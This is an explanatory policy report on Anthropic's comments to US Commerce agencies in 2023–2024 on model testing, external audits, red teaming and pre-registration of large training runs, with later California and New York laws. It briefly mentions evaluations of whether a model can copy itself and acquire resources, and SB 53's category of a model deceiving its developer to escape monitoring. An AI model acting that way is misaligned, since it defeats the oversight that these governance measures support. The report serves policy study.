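# Anthropic's responses to US federal requests for comment on AI, 2023 to 2024

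## What did the agencies ask, and what did Anthropic send them?

In 2023 and 2024, three agencies of the US Department of Commerce asked the public how developers and the government should test, audit, report on and release the most capable AI models. Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude language models, answered at least twice. In June 2023 it sent a 21-page comment on AI accountability, and in February 2024 it wrote to the government's standards agency, which had just received a long list of tasks under a presidential order on AI. The agencies opened four more consultations during 2024, but searches found no Anthropic filing for any of them.

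### How the process works

A request for comment is a notice an agency uses to ask the public questions, usually before it has settled on a policy. Some agencies call it a request for information. The agency publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, opens a numbered public file called a docket, and sets a deadline. Answering is voluntary and open to anyone, including trade associations and private citizens. The answers don't bind the agency or the people who submit them.

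A proposed rule is a later step, in which the agency publishes a draft regulation that companies will have to obey if the agency makes it final. The agency still invites comments, and federal law generally requires it to consider them, but commenters now argue over particular thresholds and deadlines rather than what the government might do in principle. Only the last of the six consultations, in September 2024, was a proposed rule.

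The three agencies have different powers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It can recommend mandatory audits of AI models but cannot impose them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and writes voluntary technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is best known for running export controls, but it also surveys industries that matter to national defence, such as semiconductors, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, lets the government compel companies to supply information for these surveys, and BIS relied on that power when it proposed reporting rules for AI.

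### Weights, compute, evaluations and red teaming

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which the developer sets by training the model on examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, producing open-weight models. Publication is hard to undo. NTIA's staff pointed out in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that people who have downloaded the weights can keep sharing them after a hosting site takes them down.

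Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce a model's weights. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The figure of 10^26 operations recurs in these consultations. A computing cluster performing 10^20 operations a second without interruption would take about twelve days to reach it. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to examine.

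Once a model exists, developers can test it directly. A model evaluation is a systematic test of what the model can do or how it behaves. It could be a multiple-choice exam in law or history, or a trial of whether the model can copy itself onto other computers. In red teaming, which is less orderly, testers try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer learns its weaknesses.

### The 2023 accountability comment

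The first consultation began on 13 April 2023 with NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). NTIA asked 34 questions about which audits, assessments, certifications and other measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. It took financial auditing, which gives investors a reason to trust a company's accounts, as its model. By 16 June, four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) had counted roughly 1,447 comments, which it intended to use in a report on AI accountability policy.

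Anthropic had set out part of its position that same April in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), a short budget proposal to the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the agency. The paper was not a response to a request for comment. The company wanted Congress to raise spending on NIST's AI programmes by $15 million over the 2023 level and to add 22 staff positions, which would have doubled the number of people working on them. NIST had already requested an estimated $5 million and 11 positions of that total, so Anthropic was in effect asking for another $10 million and 11 positions.

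Anthropic argued that AI had advanced much faster than the government's ability to measure it. It read past budgets as showing that Congress had last fully met NIST's requests for AI staff and funding in the 2020 budget round, and that staff numbers had levelled off since the start of 2022. These figures are approximate because NIST's budget combined AI with other programmes in some years. Anthropic said that with more money NIST could check whether existing evaluations were scientifically valid, design better ones, and run a voluntary testing facility for language models. The precedent was NIST's long-running test of commercial face recognition software, in which developers submit their products and compete for better results.

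Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, dated 6 June 2023, builds on this proposal and refers readers to it. It answers eleven of NTIA's 34 questions one at a time, printing each question above its answer, and an opening summary covers three more. The other twenty get no direct reply, which is normal because agencies expect respondents to choose. Most of the answers end with a list of recommendations, and the summary groups the main ones under seven headings, from funding for evaluation research to guidance on antitrust law.

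NTIA had asked about automated systems in general, and its examples included the software that employers use to screen job applicants. Anthropic limited its recommendations to highly capable, general-purpose models, the kind it builds. Its comment therefore covers frontier models (the most capable of their time) in more detail than a general answer could have, but it is of little use for auditing hiring tools.

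Several of the recommendations call for legal mandates, which would have needed Congress or an agency with regulatory powers. Anthropic wrote with NTIA's "potential role as a coordinating body" in mind, one that would set standards together with NIST, but NTIA could only pass such ideas on to the president. The comment is better read as a policy programme addressed to Washington as a whole. Anthropic seems to have seen it that way, since it said when announcing the filing in *Charting a path to AI accountability* that the recommendations captured some of its core policy proposals.

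The announcement reproduces the summary almost word for word but softens a few phrases. It replaces the comment's "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs" with "Establish pre-registration" and drops "top-down" from the description of the long-term evaluation standards. Where the two differ, the comment is the better guide to what Anthropic asked for, because it is the document the government received.

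### Executive Order 14110 and the consultations of 2024

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It assigned work to the Commerce Department and two of its agencies, NIST and NTIA. NIST had to write guidelines for evaluating and red-teaming AI models, and to help with the department's work on AI-generated content and international standards. NTIA had to report on open-weight models. The department itself had to require the developers of the most powerful models to tell the government what they were building.

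Much of this concerned a new term, the dual-use foundation model. The order defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of weights, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Safeguards do not take a model out of the category, because the definition is based on the model's underlying capability.

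NIST (2023) made the first request, in a notice of 21 December 2023. It asked for information on three subjects: guidelines for AI safety and security, ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, and global technical standards. Most of the notice was about the guidelines. It asked, for instance, how to measure whether a model worsens the risk of chemical or biological attack, who should sit on a red team, and how a developer can share a model with outside testers without exposing its intellectual property. NIST limited each response to 25 pages and gave the public until 2 February 2024 to reply.

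NIST's list of comments has about 240 entries, including one from Anthropic under the closing date, along with those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list shows that Anthropic wrote to NIST and when, but not what it recommended, and searches did not find the text of the response. The June 2023 comment is a poor substitute because it predates the order and answers different questions.

Later that month NTIA opened its consultation on open weights with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Among other things, NTIA asked whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 organisations have them or a million, whether anyone can restrict the use of weights that are already public, and whether 10^26 operations would remain a useful threshold as the technology changed. It received 332 comments, far fewer than the year before,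 and drew on them for a report to the president that July.

In a notice of 7 May, NIST (2024) invited comments on four draft documents, which covered managing the risks of generative AI, secure software development, synthetic content, and a plan for international work on standards. Responses to the December request had informed all of them except the one on secure software, which grew out of a workshop. Anthropic's February response was therefore among the material NIST had, but that alone does not show that it affected the drafts.

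The AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, released a fifth draft, AI 800-1, on 26 July. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy explained in its *Response to NIST AI 800-1 Draft* (2024) that the draft set out voluntary practices for developers to keep their models from being used to cause deliberate harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also responded, in comments dated 9 September. The AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January and invited comments again.

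BIS published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model above a set threshold, or planned to within six months, and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The law firm Akin Gump gives the thresholds in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*: more than 10^26 operations for a model, and for a computing cluster, a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second with fast connections between its machines. BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to store the sensitive information safely.

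BIS had already collected some of this information. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The notice does not name the companies. If Anthropic was one of them, it was legally required to reply, whereas public comments are voluntary.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction behind all five consultations that had followed the order, but it left the Defense Production Act in place, the statute BIS had relied on for its power to demand reports.

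| Agency | Docket | Subject | Deadline | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | NTIA-2023-0005 | AI accountability | 12 June 2023 | Filed; file dated 6 June 2023 |
| NIST | NIST-2023-0009 | Tasks under Executive Order 14110 | 2 February 2024 | Filed; listed under 2 February 2024 |
| NTIA | NTIA-2023-0009 | Open-weight models | 27 March 2024 | No filing found |
| NIST | NIST-2024-0001 | Four draft documents | 2 June 2024 | No filing found |
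| NIST (AI Safety Institute) | Document AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use foundation models | September 2024 (date of a respondent's comments) | No filing found |
| BIS | BIS-2024-0047 | Mandatory reporting (proposed rule) | 11 October 2024 | No filing found |

The December 2023 notice in the Federal Register gives the docket number as NIST-2023-0309, but NIST's bulletin publicising the request and the May 2024 notice both give it as NIST-2023-0009.

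"No filing found" means that web searches turned up no comment from Anthropic, which does not prove that it didn't file one. The research did not include reading the dockets comment by comment or a separate search for a comment on the four spring drafts, and a company can file a comment without mentioning it on its own website. A confidential filing is a less likely explanation, because NIST refused confidential comments, NTIA told respondents to leave confidential material out, and BIS accepted business secrets only if the company also supplied a public version.

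Anthropic continued to answer federal requests for comment after 2024. Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House science office that March about the national security implications of its newest models. In March 2026, it answered a NIST request on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

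## What did Anthropic recommend on model testing and outside audits?

In its June 2023 comment to NTIA, Anthropic asked for a law requiring developers to let outsiders attack their most advanced models before release. It also warned that the available tests were weak and that few people outside AI companies knew how to run them well. Much of its advice was therefore about what government and industry would have to build before such a law could work.

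### Four kinds of evaluation

Anthropic called existing evaluations "an incomplete patchwork" and sorted them into four kinds, each with its own faults.

Multiple-choice tests are the most familiar kind of model test. Two examples are MMLU, which is widely used and measures knowledge and problem solving in subjects from mathematics to law, and BBQ, which measures social bias across nine attributes such as race and gender identity. People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, though, so a good score may not reflect how a model performs in ordinary use. The tests also take a lot of work to write. BBQ took seven PhD students and a professor six months, or roughly 2.5 person-years of work. In June 2023 it still had no working public implementation, so every developer had to program it from scratch. BIG-bench, a collaborative project, produced 204 tasks of uneven quality.

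Third-party audits are tests that an independent organisation runs. Stanford University's HELM project measures many language models in the same way so that people can compare them. But Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 respond best to different styles of prompt, so testers have to choose between treating every model alike and getting the best results from each. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit developing tests for existential risks from AI, was still building its standards and tools.

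Other evaluations rely on human judgement. Anthropic pays crowdworkers to judge which models are more helpful or more harmless, then converts their choices into Elo scores, a rating method best known from chess. It admitted that helpfulness and harmlessness may not be the best things to measure. Red teaming also relies on human judgement, and its results are hard to interpret when testers fail to get dangerous information out of a model, because the model may still contain it.

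A language model can write or score the tests. Anthropic had used one to generate true-or-false statements that test a model for worrying tendencies, such as a desire for power. Human checkers agreed 90 to 100% of the time that the statements tested what they were supposed to. This suggests the statements were sound, but a model's answer to a question about power may not predict what it would do if it had a chance to gain some. Automated scoring can also be inaccurate. The RealToxicityPrompts test relies on a program that often marks harmless text as toxic, including text in African American Vernacular English.

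Anthropic wanted regulation to depend on another set of tests, for dangerous capabilities, which could use any of these methods. Testers might measure whether a model can change the beliefs of a varied sample of people, upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks. Anthropic thought such results were a better basis for rules than a model's size or training compute, which it accepted only as a stopgap. But it told NTIA that many people outside the labs overestimated how mature model testing was and wrongly assumed that precise tests existed for whatever policymakers cared about.

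### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's plan for using the results runs as follows:

1. Researchers, with more public funding, develop safety evaluations and use them to set a risk threshold.
2. The government requires developers to test all models against the threshold.
3. If a model falls below it, existing safety standards are probably sufficient. Someone verifies that the developer complies with them, and the developer deploys the model.
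4. If a model exceeds it and the safety assessments and safeguards are inadequate, the developer halts deployment and notifies regulators, who review the case at once. Oversight becomes much stricter, and the model stays unreleased until there are appropriate safeguards.

The plan doesn't cover a model that exceeds the threshold but has adequate safeguards, though presumably the developer may release it. Anthropic did not say whether the developer, an auditor or the regulator decides what counts as adequate. This matters because a company with a valuable new product has a strong reason to approve its own safeguards. Anthropic also did not propose a threshold, so no agency could have applied the procedure in 2023.

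Anthropic recommended that auditors examine a model during training, directly after training, and again before deployment. It also recommended a new audit after a large change in capability, even if nobody had retrained the model. For example, adding or removing a classifier, a program that screens the model's inputs or outputs, could dramatically change the results of a capability test.

In the near term, Anthropic wanted the law to require companies that deploy AI systems to disclose their evaluation methods and results, except for material that would expose confidential information. Congress could have acted on this immediately, since disclosure doesn't require agreement on a threshold first.

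### What outside testers would need

Anthropic proposed two ways to organise mandatory external red teaming. A central body such as NIST could do it, or many researchers could test models through an API. Either way, Anthropic wanted high-quality outside testers in place before the requirement took effect. Good red teaming takes both knowledge of a subject such as biology and skill at drawing worrying behaviour out of a model. Anthropic said that people with the second skill were rare and mostly worked at AI labs. NIST could help by coordinating experts and keeping a shared store of information about threats.

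That sequence makes sense because mandatory tests run by incompetent testers would give false assurance. But Anthropic set no date and no standard for judging when outside testers would be good enough, so a company that disliked the mandate could keep saying they weren't ready.

Good testers would also need better access than customers get. Anthropic considered it insufficient to run an evaluation once or through the ordinary customer interface. Models can often do new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model may therefore miss much of what it can do. Fine-tuning also lets the auditor see what would happen if a malicious customer retrained the model for a harmful purpose.

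An auditor with a copy of the weights could do all this, but the copy might leak or attract hackers. Anthropic preferred a fine-tuning interface, which lets the auditor retrain the model without obtaining the weights, and said it was building one for ARC. This is safer, but the developer controls the equipment and can restrict what the auditor tries. Anthropic expected that future evaluations of a model's internal workings might need the weights themselves, but said it could not keep them secure if outside companies used them regularly.

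Anthropic's advice drew on its work with ARC. Since November 2022, the two had been testing whether Anthropic's model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The auditors relied heavily on Anthropic's staff, who knew best how to get results from the model, and this took up a lot of the company's resources. Anthropic therefore proposed staff exchanges, in which auditors would work temporarily at AI companies and company employees would do the same at auditing bodies.

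Anthropic told the British government in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had also hired a third party to check its model for misuse relevant to national security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration, credits Anthropic with external red teaming because it worked with biosecurity experts and took part in a public testing challenge. Anthropic was already doing some of what it wanted the law to require, though voluntarily and on terms it had agreed to.

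### The limits Anthropic asked for

Anthropic opposed any immediate requirement that models be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. No developer could have complied, and researchers had no agreed way to measure interpretability. Anthropic asked for research grants instead, and thought a requirement might later be reasonable for models above some level of capability.

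Anthropic's advice on protecting trade secrets would have narrowed audits considerably. It recommended that auditors see only what they need to verify a particular property of the system, under strict security. Auditors could sign nondisclosure agreements, or work without direct contact with the developers and publish only general findings. Anthropic also suggested that companies might certify their own compliance with an audit, which would protect secrets well but provide little outside scrutiny.

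Anthropic argued that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model and should share liability with the businesses that build products on it and the people who use them. Each party's share might depend on how far a business had customised the model or how carefully it had vetted its customers. Sharing liability would benefit model developers, but Anthropic also suggested penalties for companies that failed to test adequately and disclose risks. It asked for protection for whistleblowers who had exhausted internal procedures. It also asked for guidance on how far AI companies could coordinate on safety under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

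Anthropic also wanted auditors to be "flexible", with assessments that were "robust but lightweight" and did not undermine American competitiveness. This condition is harder to defend, because almost any thorough audit takes time and money, and a developer could use the competitiveness requirement to resist most of them. Anthropic didn't explain how to weigh that burden against the danger of missing something.

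### Can auditors be independent of the labs?

Anthropic wanted independent audits but reported that auditors could not yet do them without help from the labs' own staff. It acknowledged the conflict of interest and proposed staff exchanges as a remedy, but said these would raise conflicts of interest too and did not explain how to resolve them. Exchanges would spread skills, but an auditor who has worked with a lab's engineers, and may want a job there, isn't obviously more independent. Anthropic also didn't say who should choose and pay the auditors.

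In *An AI policy tool for today*, Anthropic argued that people would trust AI systems more if an independent third party had validated them, and that NIST was the natural place for this work. Publicly funded testing is a better option because a government tester doesn't depend on the developer for its income. It would still need the developer's cooperation to access the model and learn how to use it.

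Anthropic suggested that auditors set the goals of an evaluation while companies use their expertise to run the tests. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) also recommended designing evaluations in close cooperation with AI experts, because only people who understand a model well can bring out its full abilities. In its own study of biological threats, however, OpenAI had outside biosecurity experts help design the tasks and grade the results, partly for objectivity. OpenAI's arrangement looks safer on this point, since a company that both runs a test and interprets the results could favour itself at either step.

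Other groups put more weight on independence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* lists independence, access, expertise and resources as things that outside testers need.

A second apparent contradiction is that Anthropic asked for "top-down" evaluation standards that companies would comply with, but urged policymakers not to define "static standards" and to treat the search for a model's hidden abilities as joint research rather than a compliance exercise. The timetable removes much of the tension, because Anthropic wanted joint research in the near term and industry-wide standards in the long term. A law can also require a test and leave an agency free to update the method. But the period in between has no end date, and during it a regulator would struggle to penalise a company over the results of research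 the company had helped to design.

Outside researchers had doubts about red teaming. Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed published exercises and research papers and concluded that red teaming had no settled structure or scope. Testers had no common rules for reporting their work, and developers often didn't make clear how they had responded. For instance, some researchers had told OpenAI and Anthropic about ways to defeat their models' safeguards, but the weaknesses mostly persisted. Feffer and colleagues warned that a company could cite the mere fact of a red-teaming exercise as an assurance of safety. Anthropic's proposal is open to this objection because it made external red teaming a condition of release without specifying what testers must cover or which findings should stop a release.

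### What NTIA took up

NTIA published its conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* on 27 March 2024. About 1,250 of the comments it had received came from individuals and about 175 from organisations, nearly half of them from industry. NTIA found broad agreement that accountability rules should reflect the level of risk, that developers should provide assurance throughout a system's life, that disclosures and evaluations needed standardising, and that the federal government should do more. Anthropic had argued for all of these, but so had many others, and NTIA's overview does not attribute the points to particular companies, so the overlap is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

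NTIA also discussed giving outside evaluators adequate access, and having the government require independent evaluation and pre-release certification or licensing in some cases. Licensing would go further than the red-teaming mandate Anthropic recommended, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model, whatever its test results.

Anthropic had asked for new rules on who owns AI-generated work, but NTIA's report mostly omits intellectual property, which the agency left to the patent and copyright offices. Anthropic had also wanted end users to share responsibility, but NTIA focused on developers and deployers.

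### The 2024 NIST filing, the drafts and the testing agreement

Without the text of Anthropic's February 2024 response to NIST, it is unknown whether the company repeated its call for mandatory external red teaming.

Feffer and colleagues read the comments sent to NIST and found industry and civil society divided over outside testers. Google wanted external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and argued that developers need not publish most of the vulnerabilities it uncovered. Intel preferred to start with technical specialists and bring in subject experts as needed. Mozilla stressed independent auditing, and the Center for AI Safety wanted red teams to include people who represented a system's expected users. Anthropic's 2023 comment was closer to the civil society groups' position on whether outsiders should test models, but closer to Google's on how much the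 public should learn from the tests.

There is also no known Anthropic comment on AI 800-1, the draft on deliberate misuse, for which NIST (2024) set a deadline of 9 September. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) supported the draft overall, as did *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. The forum's letter does not show what Anthropic itself would have said.

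Anthropic signed an agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft. NIST (2024) announced it on 29 August, eleven days before the deadline, along with a similar one for OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart.

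The agreement is closer to the joint research Anthropic had recommended in 2023 than to the mandate, because it was voluntary and NIST announced no power to delay or block a release. Anthropic continued to favour government testing under the next administration. In its March 2025 filing to the White House, it urged federal agencies to build the capacity to test American and foreign models for national security risks. Three years after its comment to NTIA, Anthropic (2026) still called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" in a policy framework, and said it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

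## What did Anthropic want developers to report to the government?

Anthropic's June 2023 comment to NTIA also proposed pre-registration, under which developers would tell their own country's government about very large training runs before starting them. This would inform officials earlier than audits and red teaming, which provide evidence about models that already exist. Anthropic reasoned that new abilities tend to appear in new and larger models, and that some of the resulting risks could threaten national security.

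### The proposed register

Anthropic suggested that developers register any run of 10^26 FLOP or more, though it thought the exact figure needed further research. It listed seven details that the government could require:

- the size of the model
- its type, such as a language model or one that also handles images
- the total computing power
- the intended completion date
- a safety plan and risk assessment
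- procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the team members responsible

A developer would already know the first four items. Reporting the other three could change its behaviour, because a company has to work out how it would halt a run before it can describe the process. But Anthropic didn't say what an official should do on receiving a poor safety plan. Under pre-registration, a developer would notify the government but would not need permission to begin.

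Anthropic wanted the law to keep the entries confidential and protect the combined data from theft and espionage, although a company could publicly announce its commitment to register. The precaution is reasonable, since a file on every large training run in the country, with the names of the people in charge, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic did not name the agency that should hold the data.

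### How large is 10^26 FLOP?

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with one trillion weights on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26, so its developer would have to register. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24, about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold, so its developer would not have to register. Halving the weights and doubling the tokens leaves the total unchanged, which is one reason compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do.

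Anthropic's proposed threshold was high for its time and aimed at the next generation of models. More than a year later, BIS wrote in its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

### Does the compute threshold contradict Anthropic's own advice?

Elsewhere in the same comment, Anthropic argued against regulating by compute. It told NTIA that compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and that rules based mainly on compute would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Yet it proposed 10^26 FLOP as both the threshold for pre-registration and grounds for an audit. It explained that good capability tests did not exist yet, so compute could serve as a "rough proxy" in the meantime.

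Treating compute as a stopgap makes sense for audits, because an auditor has a finished or partly trained model to examine, and a reliable capability test could eventually replace the compute figure. It doesn't make sense for pre-registration, which happens before there is a model to test. However good the tests become, a pre-registration rule has to rely on something the developer knows before training, such as the planned compute or the abilities of its previous model.

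A better defence is that filing seven details takes little effort, so it does little harm if the register includes some safe models. Blocking a release is a much heavier burden and should depend on what the model can do. A bigger problem is that the register would miss any developer that achieved a dangerous ability with less computing, whether through better methods or more specialised data. Anthropic also proposed no procedure for updating the threshold, even though it had just complained that compute thresholds quickly become outdated.

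### Incidents, whistleblowers and stronger measures

Through pre-registration, the government would learn about a model early in its development. For later stages, Anthropic asked for mandatory disclosure of evaluation results and standard guidelines on what companies reveal about a model's intended uses, test performance and risks. It promised to publish a model card, a short document covering these topics, with each future release.

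Anthropic also wanted industry and government to design a system together for reporting safety incidents. Developers would identify, investigate and disclose "significant safety incidents or findings in a timely manner". Including "findings" means the system would also cover a dangerous ability that a company discovers in its laboratory before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic left open what counts as "significant", when reports would be due and who would receive them.

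Anthropic's whistleblower proposal would let employees report serious violations of safety principles or best practices to a government authority once they had exhausted "robust internal procedures". This gives a company the chance to fix an honest mistake first, but an employee who believes next week's release is dangerous may not have time to go through every internal step.

Anthropic described a further set of measures more tentatively, as things the government "could also explore":

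- a registry that tracks transfers and uses of the most advanced AI chips
- safety verification of large new training runs, in addition to pre-registration
- compliance audits, by remote monitoring or on-site inspection
- enforcement against developers that break the rules
- tracking of exported weights and code for highly capable models

These measures would make the register less dependent on developers' honesty. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs many chips, so a chip registry might reveal an undeclared run. Anthropic cautioned that any such system should protect privacy and burden companies as little as possible, to avoid weakening American competitiveness. It formally recommended only that the government "consider" stricter measures.

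### The executive order and the BIS proposal

Four months after the comment, Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models above that threshold. BIS kept the threshold in its September 2024 proposal.

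| | Anthropic, June 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 FLOP or more | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^26; a separate survey for biological models |
| Timing | Before training starts | On an ongoing basis | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
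| Size, type and completion date | Listed | Not listed, though companies report planned activities | Same as the order, but BIS could ask |
| Safety | Plan and risk assessment | Red-team results and safety measures taken | Same as the order, plus other safety information |
| Halting procedures and responsible staff | Listed | Not listed | Not listed, but BIS could ask |
| Ownership and protection of weights | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
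| Computing hardware | Chip registry, as an idea to explore | Location and capacity of large clusters | Clusters above a set capacity |
| Confidentiality | New legal protections | No provision in section 4.2 | Existing protections of the Defense Production Act |

Anthropic's list mostly covers what a developer intends to do, while the order put more weight on what the developer had done and found. Until NIST wrote guidance on red teaming, the order required companies to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order also set a lower threshold for biological models, and Anthropic's comment did not. If the 70-billion-weight model above had been trained mainly on biological sequences, its training compute would have been 63 times that threshold.

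The BIS schedule would not always have given advance notice. Notifications were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June could have waited until 15 July to report it. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would have had to register before 1 June.

The matching number is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the order. Section 4.2 does not explain the figure or mention Anthropic's comment. A power of ten just above the largest existing models is also an obvious choice for anyone who wants to cover the next generation of models but not current ones.

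Anthropic has no known comment on the BIS proposal, so its opinion of the quarterly schedule is unknown. It is also unclear what formally happened to the proposed rule after the order was revoked.

### Objections to the BIS rule

Others did comment, and some repeated Anthropic's criticism of compute thresholds. Hodan Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), written for the Washington technology think tank ITIF, urged BIS to assess capabilities instead of relying on compute alone. It noted that the Commerce Department's own AI Safety Institute had recommended this in its July 2024 draft on misuse. It also asked for different reporting for open-source models. That request is partly persuasive, because a developer that has published its weights can't say who possesses them. The objection to relying on compute is weaker, because BIS would have used compute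 to decide whom to question and then asked them for the results of capability tests, among other things.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and recommended annual reports. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The estimate may be too low, but even several times as much would be a small expense for a company that can afford such a training run. Annual reports would also be a poor way to learn about runs in advance, since a company could plan, train and release a model between reports.

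Some groups considered the proposal too limited. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) supported reporting but asked for additional reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called for a confidential channel for workers and a chip registry. Anthropic had raised similar ideas about whistleblowers and chips the year before, but BIS had included neither in its proposal.

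BIS cited the Defense Production Act as its legal authority for the rule, arguing that arms manufacturers would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know whether those models were available, reliable and secure. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. An act of Congress would also have been harder for a new president to undo than an executive order.

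### What developers must report in late 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, adopted several of these ideas and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 is therefore covered. The strictest requirements apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

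Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

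The definition of an incident covers less than Anthropic's phrase "incidents or findings" would have. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

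SB 53 gives whistleblowers more freedom than Anthropic's proposal. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority without first trying internal procedures, if they reasonably believe a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute threshold and definition of an incident as California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident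 has occurred or have good reason to believe one has. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act has no whistleblower section.

Neither state requires developers to announce a training run in advance. New York comes closest by requiring a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model there. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but contains nothing about the model. A developer can file once, renew every two years, and start any number of training runs in between.

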